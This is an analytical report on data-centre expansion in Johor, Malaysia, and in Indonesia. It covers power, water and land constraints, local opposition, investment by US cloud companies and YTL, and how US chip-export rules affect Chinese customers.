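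Data centres create few permanent jobs, though they pay well. The government expected 1,429 jobs from 25 projects that received the main tax incentive, or about 57 each. Manufacturing projects approved in the first quarter of 2026 were expected to create about 1,260 jobs per billion ringgit invested, based on figures in The Star's *Malaysia secures RM92.8bil approved investments in 1Q 2026* (2026). Services projects, where data centres made up more than half of the investment, were expected to create about 325. Entry-level data-centre jobs typically pay RM3,000 to RM7,000 a month, compared with a national median of about RM2,800, according to central-bank estimates in Nikkei Asia.

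AMRO does not estimate how much tax revenue the incentives cost. At the ordinary 24% rate, a full allowance on RM1 billion of spending could save a company RM240 million if it earned enough profit to use the whole allowance. The cost to the treasury could be large, but some of these companies would not have come without the incentives and would then have paid no tax in Malaysia.

### The local argument over the boom

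Supporters can point to economic benefits that continue after construction. AMRO estimates that about 70% of the value added from operating spending stays in Malaysia, mainly as rent and utility payments, and selling computing power to foreigners earns export income. Some of the rent will still leave the country as profit because many landlords are foreign. Jabez Tan of Structure Research, which studies the industry, told Nikkei Asia that a hub also attracts submarine cables and further investment, as happened in Singapore. The state shows early signs of this. FIC Global, a Taiwanese manufacturer, chose Johor over Penang for two factories making parts for optical modules, partly because of Johor's data centres.

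Sceptics think Malaysia is getting too little in return for what it has committed to data centres. Fulcrum's *Data Centres, Energy Demand and Sustainability* argues that the country appears to have overcommitted, especially in Johor. If data centres do not use the power they reserved, TNB may be left with equipment that other customers have to pay for. According to *Data centre demand to energise TNB growth*, operators must pay for contracted power even if they don't use it, but only for their first five years. Residents also have to share water and electricity with the industry, and Johor Bahru's mayor has said that investment should not come at residents' expense.

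The sceptics' case is strongest for unbuilt data centres. Johor's existing space is almost full, but Malaysia has little domestic demand for AI chips, so new buildings depend on foreign tenants and on US permission to use the chips. Dedi Iskandar of the research firm datacenterHawk warned in 2025 that operators who could not get chips might find "no takers" for their buildings. After the US rule of November 2026, the former project manager who spoke to Mustaffa said up to half of the contracted future capacity in Southeast Asia might never open.

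## Power, water and land limits in Johor

Transmission lines will probably limit new data centres in Johor before power plants, water or land do. Malaysia appears to have enough generating capacity until about 2029, but the national utility, TNB, has to carry much of that power to a few districts of one state. The state government has already rejected some designs over water. Operators can avoid this limit by cooling without evaporation, though that uses more electricity. Land is plentiful and cheap compared with the buildings on it, and disputes over it are mostly about how close data centres are to homes.

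### Reserved power and actual use

Data centres drew 148 MW from TNB's grid in early 2024 and 850 MW at the end of 2025, according to *Powering Malaysia's Next Infrastructure Supercycle* (Teh, 2026), a research note from the investment bank Kenanga. Completed connections grew faster than use over 2025, from about 1,900 MW to 4,500 MW, so the share of connected capacity that data centres used fell from 21% to 19%. In late 2024, TNB's managers had told analysts that this share would reach 60% to 70% by the end of that year, according to The Star's *Higher power needs from data centres to lift TNB* (2024).

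The Energy Commission's figure of 47% for June 2025 divides the same electricity use by a smaller total. W.Media's *Data centers in Malaysia consume 50% of declared demand; risks stranded assets* (2025) gives 603 MW in use out of 1,276 MW declared. TNB had completed connections for more than 1,900 MW by then, so the 1,276 MW presumably excludes power operators had reserved for later stages.

Much of the gap arises because operators build in phases but sign for their full power supply early, in case more is not available later. TM Nxera, a joint venture of Telekom Malaysia and the data-centre arm of Singapore's Singtel, signed for 280 MW at its Johor campus, according to W.Media's *TM Nxera secures 280MW power from TNB for Johor data center* (2026). The data centre it has built so far is rated at 64 MW. Teh writes that a finished shell also typically takes 12 to 18 months to go live.

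Data centres' electricity use also varies through the day, and the connection has to cover the peak. The Energy Commission's chief executive told Eco-Business, in *Malaysia’s electricity tariff reforms will help companies measure true cost*, that data centres use more at lunchtime and at night, when people are on TikTok or shopping online. The commission also thinks some applications for power are probably speculative.

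Bernama's *The Rise of Data Centres* points out that planners have to size the grid for the peaks that operators declare. By the end of 2025, data centres had signed for 7,500 MW. Teh's forecasts add 1,330 MW of data-centre demand every year until 2030, enough to bring their use to the full 7,500 MW. In 2025 their use rose by 445 MW. If they draw only half of the 7,500 MW in 2030, demand will be 3,750 MW lower than the forecasts assume, which is nearly the capacity of three large gas-fired plants.

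The energy ministry seems to expect data centres to use the reserved power eventually. It forecasts that they will consume 73,274 gigawatt-hours in 2035, or up to 31% of total demand, according to Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* (2026). That is an average of 8.4 GW, about the same as the combined maximum demand in all the supply agreements TNB had signed by mid-2026.

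The government has tried to make the declarations more accurate. Since early 2026 operators have had to declare their demand year by year instead of locking in their maximum, and to use 85% of what they declare, according to W.Media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers* (2026). TNB also has some financial protection. RHB Research, quoted in *Data centre demand to energise TNB growth*, expects operators' guaranteed payments over their first five years to cover all of TNB's capital spending to supply them. Those payments protect spending on cables and substations better than spending on power plants, which need customers for decades.

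### Power plants and fuel

A grid's reserve margin is its generating capacity above peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. Malaysia's fell from 29% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, according to the Energy Commission's *ST Performance Booklet* (2026). AMRO projects 28% to 36% for 2024–2030, so the 2025 margin was already below that range, though still comfortable. TransitionZero's *Malaysia data centres* (2026), a modelling study, finds that the peninsula can meet demand through 2029 without major new plants, although its gas plants may have to run up to 76% more.

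Three old coal plants, with 6,400 MW between them, reach the end of their contracts between 2029 and 2031. Teh calculates that with those closures, and only 2,348 MW of confirmed new plants, the peninsula would fall 20.2% short of peak demand in 2030. Even with no closures and no new plants, it would be 1.3% short. Both results assume that data centres use all the power they have reserved, so both are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

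The government is also unlikely to let the coal plants close without replacing them. EdgeProp's *Data centres guzzle one third Malaysia’s electricity 2035* reports that it is extending the lives of older thermal plants and has invited bids for new gas-fired ones. TNB plans to add 11.8 GW by 2033 against 6.6 GW of retirements, a net gain of 5.2 GW. The ministry expects peak demand to rise by 12.2 GW between 2026 and 2035, so other companies will have to build as well. Turbines are scarce worldwide, but TNB has secured six and the generator Malakoff four. YTL's power company, which is also a data-centre landlord, has two.

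Coal supplies 58.5% of the electricity and gas 33.5%, according to the Energy Commission. National policy rules out new coal plants, so gas has to meet most of the growth in demand. In April 2026 demand on the peninsula was 11.5% higher than a year earlier, and gas-fired generation was 50.5% higher, according to Dawn's *Malaysia steps on gas, cuts coal use as power demand surges* (2026). A heatwave caused part of that increase.

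Operators reply that they are buying renewable power. In what is probably the largest deal, DayOne (2026) announced contracts with TNB companies for about 1.5 GW of solar panels, measured at full sun, and 2.2 GWh of batteries. Panels in Malaysia produce roughly a sixth of their rated output on average, so these would supply about 250 MW, a little over half the IT power that Epoch AI estimates for DayOne's Nusajaya campus. The contracts would replace a good deal of fossil power, but DayOne would still depend on the grid at night because the batteries could run the campus's computers for less than five hours.

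### Tariffs and transmission lines

The electricity tariff introduced in July 2025 groups business customers by connection voltage rather than by sector, as the old one did. The Energy Commission described the change as an average rate cut of 19%, but it raised costs for large data centres by 10% to 15%. The increase has not obviously deterred builders. Malaysia's average tariff is still the lowest among the five main South-East Asian economies that AMRO compares, and TNB's managers said in July 2026 that enquiries from data centres remained strong.

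Data centres in Johor find it harder to get a grid connection than to pay for power. NewPages' *Johor’s Data Centre Expansion Could Consume 40% of State Electricity by 2035* reports a study by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which found that the main problem is now delivering electricity to the places where data centres cluster, rather than generating it. MET Property's *Johor Data Centre Boom Faces Power Grid Bottlenecks Despite Strong Investment* (2026) likewise describes grid connections and infrastructure approvals as the main influence on whether projects open on time. Johor has roughly 5.6 GW, or about 68%, of the data-centre capacity that TNB has contracted. If fully used, that would equal about a quarter of the peninsula's peak demand in 2026.

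TNB's fast track had delivered 33 projects by March 2026, according to The Star's *TNB’s RM43bil grid modernisation gears up for rapid growth* (2026). In October, TNB promised to connect every approved data centre within a year, as The Star's *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid* (2026) reports. The promise covers only approved projects, so it gives little indication of how long approval takes.

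The regulator has allowed TNB to spend RM42.8 billion on the grid in 2025–2027, about twice as much as in the previous period. TNB may spend RM16.3 billion of this only if demand from data centres and other new users appears, which reduces the risk of building grid capacity that goes unused.

The shortage of grid capacity mainly affects newcomers. In March 2026, data centres that were already connected left more than 3,400 MW of their maximum demand unused. A new project may have to wait for another line or substation while data centres nearby hold capacity they are not using. If the 85% rule works, it could free capacity sooner than TNB can build it.

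Some local businesses fear that the grid will become less reliable. The Star's *Malaysia is betting on data centers to boost its economy* (2025) describes Lau, an aquarium-fish farmer in Johor Bahru who was planning to move to Thailand because he expected longer power cuts. The reserve margin has so far fallen too little to make longer cuts likely, but a local line can fail even when the country has power to spare.

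### How much water cooling takes

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. In a data centre with evaporative cooling, water carries the heat to a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and takes the heat with it. Evaporating one litre removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. A megawatt of computers running all day gives off 24,000 kilowatt-hours, which evaporates about 36,000 litres. The operator must also drain and replace some of the remaining water before minerals build up in it, which brings daily water use to 40,000 litres or slightly more.

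A 100 MW data centre at full load therefore needs about 4 million litres of water a day. Newswav's *Data centre boom raises concerns over strain on cities, utilities and liveability* gives the same estimate and equates it to the needs of a small town. Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50 MW data centre uses as much water as 2,200 households, according to DealStreetAsia's *The resources debate tests Malaysia's scorching data centre build-out*. At that rate, Johor's live data centres would use the same amount of water as about 49,000 households if they all ran at full load and used evaporative cooling. Their actual consumption is lower because many of their servers are not yet running and some sites use other cooling methods.

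Johor has little water to spare. It relies on 16 dams, and two major disruptions in 2025 affected more than a million people, according to an environmentalist quoted in The Star's *Experts* (2026). Residents near a data centre that the Chinese operator ZDATA is building in Iskandar Puteri have already complained of falling water pressure. ZDATA said its site was not the cause.

Operators have two main ways to use less drinking water. They can cool with air or sealed water loops, which lose very little water but need more electricity in Johor's climate. Or they can keep their cooling towers and fill them with treated wastewater, as the recycling plant at Sedenak Tech Park allows. Recycling does not reduce the volume a data centre uses, but it leaves more drinking water for households. An interviewee in Asia Real Estate Summit's *What Johor’s data centre boom means for those living beside it*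 argues that regulators should look at where the water comes from as closely as at how many litres are used per unit of computing power.

### What Johor refused in November 2025

Johor restricted water use in two steps. According to W.Media's *Stressing over Johor’s ‘water stress’* (2025), the South China Morning Post reported on 17 November 2025 that the state had told data centres with evaporative or other water-intensive cooling to wait until 2027 for approval of their water supply. Nine days later, the media reported a stricter rule from Mohd Jafni Md Shukor, who chairs the state's housing and local government committee. According to The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025), Johor would stop approving new applications for "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centres. The rule did not apply to data centres already running. W.Media's *Johor stops approving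 Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers* (2025) also reports a requirement to use reclaimed water.

The tiers are a poor way to identify heavy water users. In the industry's usual four-tier scale, devised by the Uptime Institute, they measure how well a data centre keeps running during maintenance or equipment failures. They do not determine whether it uses evaporative cooling. Large commercial data centres are normally Tier 3 or higher, as TM Nxera's campus is, so the refusal probably excludes few of them.

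The state's figures are also hard to believe. Mohd Jafni said that lower-tier data centres could use up to 50 million litres a day, about 200 times as much as higher-tier ones, which typically use 200,000. At 40,000 litres per megawatt, 50 million litres would cool 1,250 MW, more than all the live capacity in Johor, while 200,000 litres would cool only 5 MW. A large Tier 3 campus can stay within that smaller amount only if it uses almost no evaporative cooling.

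The delay until 2027 is therefore probably the more effective restriction, because it applies to the cooling method. A property specialist quoted in Newswav's *Johor residents raise concerns over data centre construction* says water availability is becoming "a de facto planning control", and that projects that need too much water face redesign, delay or relocation. Most developers can redesign, so the restriction is more likely to change how they build than to stop them. It also moves some of the burden from the water supply to the grid.

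### The vetting committee

The Johor Data Centre Development Coordinating Committee decides which projects the state approves. TechNave's *Johor cancels plans for data centres* lists its six criteria:

- water and energy consumption;
- environmental impact;
- water and energy efficiency;
- access to fibre-optic cables;
- alternative sources of water;
- cooling systems that need less water.

Twenty agencies reviewed the tier rule before the state adopted it, according to The Iskandarian's *Johor limits approval of data centres*. The chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, has said Johor would "never approve any project" that brings hardship to the people.

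It is harder to judge how strict the committee is in practice. The criteria list the subjects it considers but not the limits a project must meet. In November 2026 Natazha Harris, the head of the state investment agency, counted 65 projects "in various stages of approval". That total reflects developers' continued interest but does not show how many projects the committee has turned down.

### Land and its price

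Data centres take up little of Johor's land. Teh lists 16 land sales for data centres in the state between November 2023 and April 2026, covering about 728 acres (295 hectares). Microsoft bought more than a third of this land, and other buyers include Japan's NTT and the chip-rental company Megaspeed. The total is slightly larger than the first phase of Sedenak Tech Park. The list omits some large campuses, including YTL's in Kulai, but Johor covers about 19,000 square kilometres, so even several times as much land would be a tiny share of the state.

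Land prices are rising in parts of Johor. The developer Crescendo sold one site in Kota Tinggi, in the east of the state, for RM5 million an acre in November 2025 and another for RM7 million an acre five months later, though the plots may differ in quality. Even the higher price would be minor for a data-centre operator. Business Today's *Malaysia’s Energy Sector Receive Fresh Boost From DC Growth* (2026) reports that YTL has bought 145 acres at Sedenak for another 1 GW of planned capacity. At that density, about 7 MW per acre, land at RM7 million an acre would cost about US$250,000 per megawatt, compared with the roughly US$10 million per megawatt it cost to build Princeton Digital's first Sedenak campus.

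What operators need is land near a strong grid connection, water and fibre. In southern Johor that often means land near housing estates too.

### Dust, noise and house prices

Malaysia's first public protest against a data centre was on 7 February 2026. More than 50 people gathered outside ZDATA's construction site in Iskandar Puteri, according to the South China Morning Post's *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces backlash as residents protest*. They wanted compensation for any harm from the project and an end to the dust. Residents said they could no longer dry laundry on their balconies. According to Kontinentalist, the protesters represented 1,000 people, and the nearest home is less than a kilometre from the site.

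Asia News Network's *‘Lesson’ for Malaysia’s Johor* reports that residents also wanted the chief minister's office to explain the state's plans and their effect on water and power. The land developer, Tropicana Firstwide, set up two free car washes in response to the dust. Residents also complained that builders had levelled the green hills behind their houses. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *Residents in Malaysia’s Johor choke on dust, noise* that villagers in Pasir Gudang, on the other side of Johor Bahru, have complained of dust and noise from a different site.

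Noise, unlike construction dust, can continue for as long as the data centre runs. Cooling equipment and ventilation make a constant low hum that can pass through the walls of houses, and backup generators add to it. A local assemblyman has said that data centres should not be too close to homes, and others have suggested building new ones in Kulai and the rural district of Pontian. That would spare residents of Iskandar Puteri, though TNB might have to build more power lines to reach the new sites.

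The transmission lines are already drawing complaints. *Johor's data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that more than 200 transmission towers stand around Iskandar Puteri, and that about one in five appear to date from late 2025 or after. It is unclear how many of them serve data centres. Natazha told the newspaper that, because of the industry, TNB and the water supplier, Ranhill SAJ, had brought forward upgrades planned for 2030 or 2035.

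Lee Shi Qing, a finance manager, paid about RM1 million for a house in the Eco Botanic estate and put it up for sale after TM Nxera's data centre and new pylons appeared nearby. She had two enquiries in six months. Scientific evidence does not establish a health risk at such distances, but Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor Bahru, says that homes beside pylons can still lose a significant share of potential buyers.

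That effect is difficult to separate from the weak housing market. Johor had 4,222 completed homes and 9,946 serviced apartments unsold in the first half of 2026, more than any other state. Lee herself thinks the main problem is that developers have built too many houses in the area.

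## US cloud companies and Nvidia-backed projects in Malaysia

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have together pledged almost $32 billion for Malaysia since 2023. By late 2026 at least three of them had sites in service, but nearly half the money was for Google projects due in 2027 and 2028. In Johor, the Malaysian conglomerate YTL is building an AI data centre that uses Nvidia's chips. US companies can still lease data-centre space or sell cloud services to Chinese customers.

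Mustaffa reports that the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion of approved investment across all industries, compared with around RM38 billion each for China and Singapore.

### What the cloud companies have opened

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that a company uses to sell computing to outside customers. Amazon Web Services opened its Malaysian cloud region in August 2024 and said it would invest about $6.2 billion in the country by 2038. That averages less than $450 million a year, compared with $7.5 billion a year for Google's latest pledge.

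In May 2024, Microsoft promised to invest $2.2 billion in Malaysia and announced plans to train 200,000 Malaysians in AI skills (Fortune, 2024). Its first cloud region there, Malaysia West, opened in May 2025 with three data centres in the Kuala Lumpur area (MEA Tech Watch, *Microsoft to Launch Second Cloud Region in Malaysia to Accelerate AI*, 2025). A second region, in Johor Bahru, is part of the same investment plan, and Microsoft (2025) still described it as "upcoming" in November 2025.

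Google's first pledge, also in May 2024, was $2 billion for a data centre and a cloud region at Elmina Business Park in Greater Kuala Lumpur. According to Google Cloud's *Advancing Malaysia Together* (2024), the data centre runs Google's own services, such as Search and Maps, for users around the world, while the region serves businesses and public bodies. SoyaCincau's *Google to build new data centres in Port Dickson, Puncak Alam, Serendah* (2026) reports that the Elmina data centre was live by November 2026. The three new sites are all outside Johor, so Google can avoid that state's crowded grid.

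The new sites are part of the $15 billion that Google plans to spend in 2027 and 2028. Google projects that the sites will sustain more than 9,000 local jobs a year, according to The Express Tribune's *Google unveils $15 billion data centre investment in Malaysia* (2026). That figure almost certainly includes indirect jobs, such as those at suppliers, because data centres employ few people.

Oracle expects to invest $6.5 billion, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom*. It is among the companies building large AI facilities at Sedenak Tech Park, and it has supplied computing power to ByteDance.

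| Company | Pledge | In service by late 2026 | Announced, under construction or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $6.2 billion by 2038 | Cloud region, since August 2024 | Further spending until 2038 |
| Google | $2 billion in 2024, plus $15 billion for 2027–28 | Elmina data centre | Three more sites planned; opening of the cloud region unconfirmed |
| Microsoft | $2.2 billion | Malaysia West region, since May 2025 | Second region, in Johor Bahru |
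| Oracle | $6.5 billion | Unconfirmed | AI facilities at Sedenak Tech Park |

Totals of such pledges can overstate the American share. In early 2025 Hong Leong, a Malaysian research house, calculated that US-headquartered technology giants accounted for 91% of $23.3 billion in major investments announced over the previous year, TechNode Global reports. The total appears to combine the four cloud companies' pledges at the time ($16.9 billion), ByteDance's $2.1 billion and a $4.3 billion project by YTL and Nvidia. The American share is 91% if the YTL project counts as American and about 73% if it does not.

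### YTL, Nvidia and the Kulai campus

YTL Power, the conglomerate's utility company, announced a partnership with Nvidia in December 2023. In March 2024 it formed a subsidiary, YTL AI Cloud, to install and run a supercomputer at the group's campus in Kulai. The machine was to be part of DGX Cloud, Nvidia's service for renting out AI computers hosted by partner companies. YTL is therefore a neocloud as well as a landlord, and Nvidia is mainly its supplier and sales partner.

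The supercomputer consists of GB200 NVL72 racks, each with 72 Blackwell chips that work together like a single processor. BusinessToday's *YTL data centre among world’s first to adopt Nvidia Blackwell* (2024) puts the speed of each rack at 1.4 exaflops, or 1.4 billion billion operations a second, and the planned speed of the whole machine at more than 300 exaflops. If both figures use the same numerical precision, YTL needs about 214 racks. These would hold about 15,400 chips, nearly seven times as many as the Indonesian cluster that INF Tech used, and equivalent to some 38,500 H100s. At about 120 kilowatts each, the racks would draw about 26 megawatts.

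YTL completed the first Nvidia-powered facility in October 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia completes first Nvidia-powered data centre in Johor* (2025). It is unclear how many of the planned chips are now running. YTL also intended to add Blackwell Ultra, a newer version of the chip, according to Bernama's *YTL AI Cloud To Lead The Adoption Of Latest NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*.

YTL had invested RM10 billion (US$2.38 billion) in its AI programme by the time the facility was complete, according to w.media's *YTL Power completes Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor*. Half went into data centres and half into "AI solutions", including a Malaysian language model called Ilmu. The "AI solutions" half presumably includes the Nvidia machines, since a national language model alone should cost far less than US$1.2 billion. YTL therefore probably owns the supercomputer's chips, though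 a lender or a special-purpose company may hold them, as is common among neoclouds.

In 2024 YTL used the often-quoted figure of 500 MW for a solar power plant on the campus site, TechNode Global reports, but Bernama later used it for the data-centre campus itself. Solar panels rated at 500 MW would supply only about 80 MW on average in Malaysia and nothing at night, so they could not run a 500 MW campus without a large supply from the grid.

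YTL's plans for the campus have since grown to 600 MW and then 1,200 MW. At the end of October 2025, its managing director, Yeoh Seok Hong, said 300 MW was "being built and commissioned". Free Malaysia Today's *YTL Power’s Johor AI data centre campus to hit full capacity* (2025) reports that he expected the campus to be full within two years. The 300 MW covers capacity under construction and capacity nearly ready for use, not live capacity.

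YTL uses much of the campus to house other companies' computers. It supplies space, power, cooling and network connections to customers that include US hyperscalers, according to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China* (2026). Tenants may bring their own chips. Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, has said Speedmatrix does so at the data centres it rents in the country. The New York Times reported that some of Speedmatrix's chips were at a YTL site, doing work for Alibaba, but YTL calls reports linking it to the controversy "completely untrue".

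### How sovereign the AI is

Sovereign AI is AI that a country runs on infrastructure it controls. YTL claims that its cloud and Ilmu will make Malaysia one of the first countries in the region to benefit from "true Sovereign AI", TechNode Global reports. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim called Ilmu Malaysia's first large language model, although the Malaysian start-up Mesolitica had released a smaller one, MaLLaM, in early 2024.

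The claim is strongest for data and daily operations. YTL plans to host government services and AI services for citizens, according to EdgeProp's *YTL Power completes first Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor*. A Malaysian company would control the building, the user accounts and the model. Malaysian agencies might prefer this to an American cloud because US courts can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

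Malaysia does not control the supply of chips. YTL depends on Nvidia for replacements, and US export rules determine whether it can import them. If the United States tightened those rules, YTL's existing chips would keep working, but the company might be unable to expand or to replace worn-out machines.

YTL never intended the supercomputer only for Malaysians. In the original announcement, YTL AI Cloud's *YTL Creates One of the World’s Most Advanced Supercomputers*, Yeoh said he was excited to bring its computing power to the Asia Pacific region. Even if Malaysians used the whole machine at its planned size, they would use less than a tenth of the 300 MW then under construction or nearly ready. The rest of the campus could still benefit the country through rent and wages, which are separate from sovereign AI.

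Demand from the Malaysian government is also uncertain. Yeoh said in 2025 that the pace of further expansion would depend on how quickly the government adopted AI. The government set aside RM5.9 billion for AI in its 2026 budget, but that money was for the whole sector and didn't commit the government to renting YTL's chips.

People in the industry disagree about YTL's prospects. Emily Hong, chief executive of Wiwynn, told Nikkei Asia that YTL was a prime example of the new business in sovereign AI, though she has an interest in its success because Wiwynn is helping YTL build its AI data centres. Peter Wu, who runs Taiwan AI Cloud, which builds supercomputers, and who helped Taiwan's government build one, said he had not yet seen many sovereign AI projects in Malaysia. He thinks companies come mainly because data centres are cheap to put there. Wu made these comments in late 2025, around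 the time YTL's cloud began operating, so domestic use may have grown since.

### American companies with Chinese customers

Before November 2026, a US cloud company could generally rent advanced chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, as a Malaysian neocloud could, because renting did not transfer the chips to the customer. Oracle's business with ByteDance is an example.

American data-centre landlords are less directly involved in the computing, because under colocation they need not buy or import any chips. One example is AirTrunk, which is owned by a Blackstone-led group and won its Singapore award jointly with ByteDance. YTL says the US rule of November 2026 does not affect its colocation business because the rule focuses on companies that import chips or sell computing services to customers from D:5 countries. If YTL is right, the same should apply to American landlords. However, YTL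 has a commercial interest in this reading, and landlords still lose business if their tenants cannot get chips.

US export law also places some duties on landlords. It forbids anyone to store or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. So a landlord that learns a tenant is about to send servers to China illegally can't keep housing them. But the duty applies only if the landlord knows of the violation, and colocation landlords often don't know of it.

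Washington regards US-headquartered operators as safer largely because it has more power over them. It can demand their records, fine them and prosecute their executives without another government's help. A hyperscaler also needs new chips for sites worldwide, so losing access to those chips would usually cost it far more than one Chinese contract is worth. A small neocloud with a single large customer may have much less to lose.

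The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have written the preference for US cloud companies into law. It put Malaysia in Tier 2, the middle of three groups of countries, and limited how many chips most buyers there could import. But US cloud companies could apply for a blanket approval to ship chips to their data centres around the world.

An approved US cloud company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. It could place no more than 25% outside the United States and its closest allies, a cap that MIDA also mentions, and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. Some Malaysian coverage, such as *US imposes AI export curbs*, wrongly describes these companies as able to build in Tier 2 countries without restrictions.

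That rule never took effect, but the November 2026 rule also includes an exclusion for US-headquartered companies.

### Oversight and extra capacity

Supporters of these projects can argue that someone will meet Malaysia's demand for computing, and that the United States is better off if American companies do. Their technology then becomes the local standard, US investigators can obtain their customer records, and the companies can cut off customers that break the rules. A hyperscaler that owns its servers and controls access to the building is unlikely to let anyone move the servers to China, so American operators are a good safeguard against diversion.

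They are a weaker safeguard against remote access. A Chinese company that rents a Blackwell cluster from Oracle gets much the same computing power as it would from a neocloud. Without live monitoring of what customers run, American oversight may consist only of records that investigators can examine afterwards, when a customer could already have trained a model.

How much capacity American projects add for Chinese customers depends on whether the data centres are built for a company's own services or for tenants. Google, Amazon and Microsoft build AI data centres to support their own services, according to Nikkei Asia, while many independent landlords build before they have found enough tenants. If Google's data centre at Elmina mostly runs Search and Maps, it adds little for Chinese companies to rent. A half-empty colocation building with American investors may add much more, because its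 owner needs tenants and may find them in China.

American projects can also leave less power for Chinese ones where it is scarce. In Johor, a grid connection that goes to Microsoft cannot go to a landlord with Chinese tenants. The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025) reports that industry insiders and analysts expected slower data-centre growth in Malaysia to hinder Chinese access to chips. If they are right, American competition for the same power should have a similar effect, at least until the utility TNB expands the grid.

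The projects have also made Malaysia less dependent on Chinese demand. After BIS restated its licence requirement for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries in May 2026, analysts considered Malaysia's data-centre industry largely insulated but saw more risk for the parts that depend on Chinese hyperscalers, according to Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm*. Google announced its $15 billion plan five months later, just before the new US rule increased the pressure on those parts.

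## Indonesia and Thailand as smaller hubs

Indonesia and Thailand are smaller hubs than Johor and are alternatives for data-centre tenants that cannot get what they need in Malaysia. Neither now offers Chinese companies easier access to US chips than Malaysia does, because the US licence rule of November 2026 covers all three countries. Nvidia is a partner in several of Indonesia's largest AI projects, including one on Batam, an island near Singapore. Thailand's government approved tens of billions of dollars of data-centre investment, including a $25 billion expansion by TikTok, before pausing 166 projects in September 2026 to write common rules for them.

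### Jakarta and Batam

Most of Indonesia's data centres are in and around Jakarta. Greater Jakarta has 67.7% of the capacity counted by the consultancy KPMG (2026). Indonesian data centres are small by Johor's standards. Princeton Digital has 33 MW across six sites in Indonesia, compared with a total capacity of 190 MW at its Sedenak campus in Johor. Equinix has 32 MW at a single Indonesian site, and the operator Digital Edge has 40 MW at two.

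Developers plan much larger campuses outside the capital. According to TechNode Global, the operator BDx has arranged grid connections with the state electricity company, PLN, for two campuses in West Java. The larger one, at Jatiluhur, is designed to eventually reach up to 650 MW.

Batam is about 20 km from Singapore and competes with Johor for companies that want to be near Singapore but cannot find space or power there. BTW Media attributes the island's appeal to its greater supply of power and land. Johor's early advantage was faster construction. DayOne had two buildings running at its Nusajaya campus in Johor about 18 months after clearing began, while the first two buildings at its Batam campus took almost three years.

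Oracle leases those Batam buildings. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that the site has 72 MW of live IT power and chips equivalent to 84,000 H100s, after a third building opened in April 2026. Its power is about 15% of Epoch AI's estimate for Nusajaya. The Batam site uses evaporative cooling, which Johor now discourages in new projects.

DayOne's next Batam campus is much larger. In April 2026 the company signed an agreement with PLN and the island's development authority for a 450 MW supply, which would reportedly make it PLN's largest data-centre customer (The Jakarta Post, 2026). According to a promotional article in The Jakarta Post (2026), PLN is to deliver the power in stages over 2026 and 2027 to an industrial park at Kabil.

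The Australian company Firmus Technologies plans to fill a 360 MW campus in the same park with Nvidia chips. The PLN agreement is probably for this project, since 450 MW would cover 360 MW of computers and another 25% for cooling and losses. W.Media's *Firmus & DayOne to co-develop 360MW Nvidia AI factory in Batam* (2026) sets out the terms. Firmus will buy up to 170,000 Nvidia processors for delivery in 2027 and 2028. It will rent them mainly to young AI companies, which lack the credit ratings that get large companies better prices. Firmus expects up to $30 billion from customers' advance commitments in the first six years. Nvidia will sell the chips and also take a share of the rental revenue.

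If each processor is at least as fast as the Blackwell chips in INF Tech's Indonesian cluster, the full campus would have at least 425,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate for Nusajaya. Firmus expects to open the campus in the first quarter of 2027, according to Quartz (2026), but it made the plan before the US rule changed. Morrison Foerster notes that the new licence requirement does not apply to qualifying buyers and end users with US headquarters or a US parent. Firmus is Australian and DayOne is based in Singapore, so the project will probably need licences unless its customers qualify.

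RangeIDC, a Chinese operator listed in Shenzhen, also plans a $5 billion AI data centre on 30 hectares at Nongsa in Batam, according to *RangeIDC Backs $5 Billion AI Data Centre in Batam, Indonesia* (Ashish, 2026). It would be the company's first site outside China. RangeIDC could supply the building without buying US chips, but its tenants would still have to obtain them.

### Indosat, Nvidia and the INF Tech cluster

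The telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison is Nvidia's main Indonesian partner in these plans. The two companies are working with the US network-equipment maker Cisco and Indonesia's communications ministry to set up a national AI centre with Blackwell chips, according to NVIDIA's *Indonesia on Track to Achieve Sovereign AI Goals*. Indosat wants a part in every stage of the AI business, from energy and chips to models, according to Fortune's (2026) profile of its chief executive, Vikram Sinha.

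In August 2026 Indosat, Nvidia and the Finnish company Nokia joined a neocloud called Zankore, led by the Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo. Fortune (2026) reports that Zankore aims to contract 1 GW of AI computing in Indonesia. That is almost as much as Johor's live capacity, but it is a target for future contracts.

Indosat had already shown how an Indonesian company could supply US chips to a Chinese user. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced a cluster of about 2,300 Blackwell chips through three sales:

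1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley.
2. Aivres built them into 32 racks and sold these to Indosat for about $100 million, or roughly $43,000 per chip including the rest of the server.
3. Indosat installed the racks in Jakarta and rented their computing power to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care.

According to the newspaper's sources, whose account PC Gamer summarises, Indosat bought the servers only after it had secured the Chinese company INF Tech as a customer.

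A second Chinese connection was Inspur, a server company that owns a third of Aivres's parent. In 2023, the United States put Inspur on its Entity List, which restricts sales of US-controlled goods to the companies named. It alleged that Inspur had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military.

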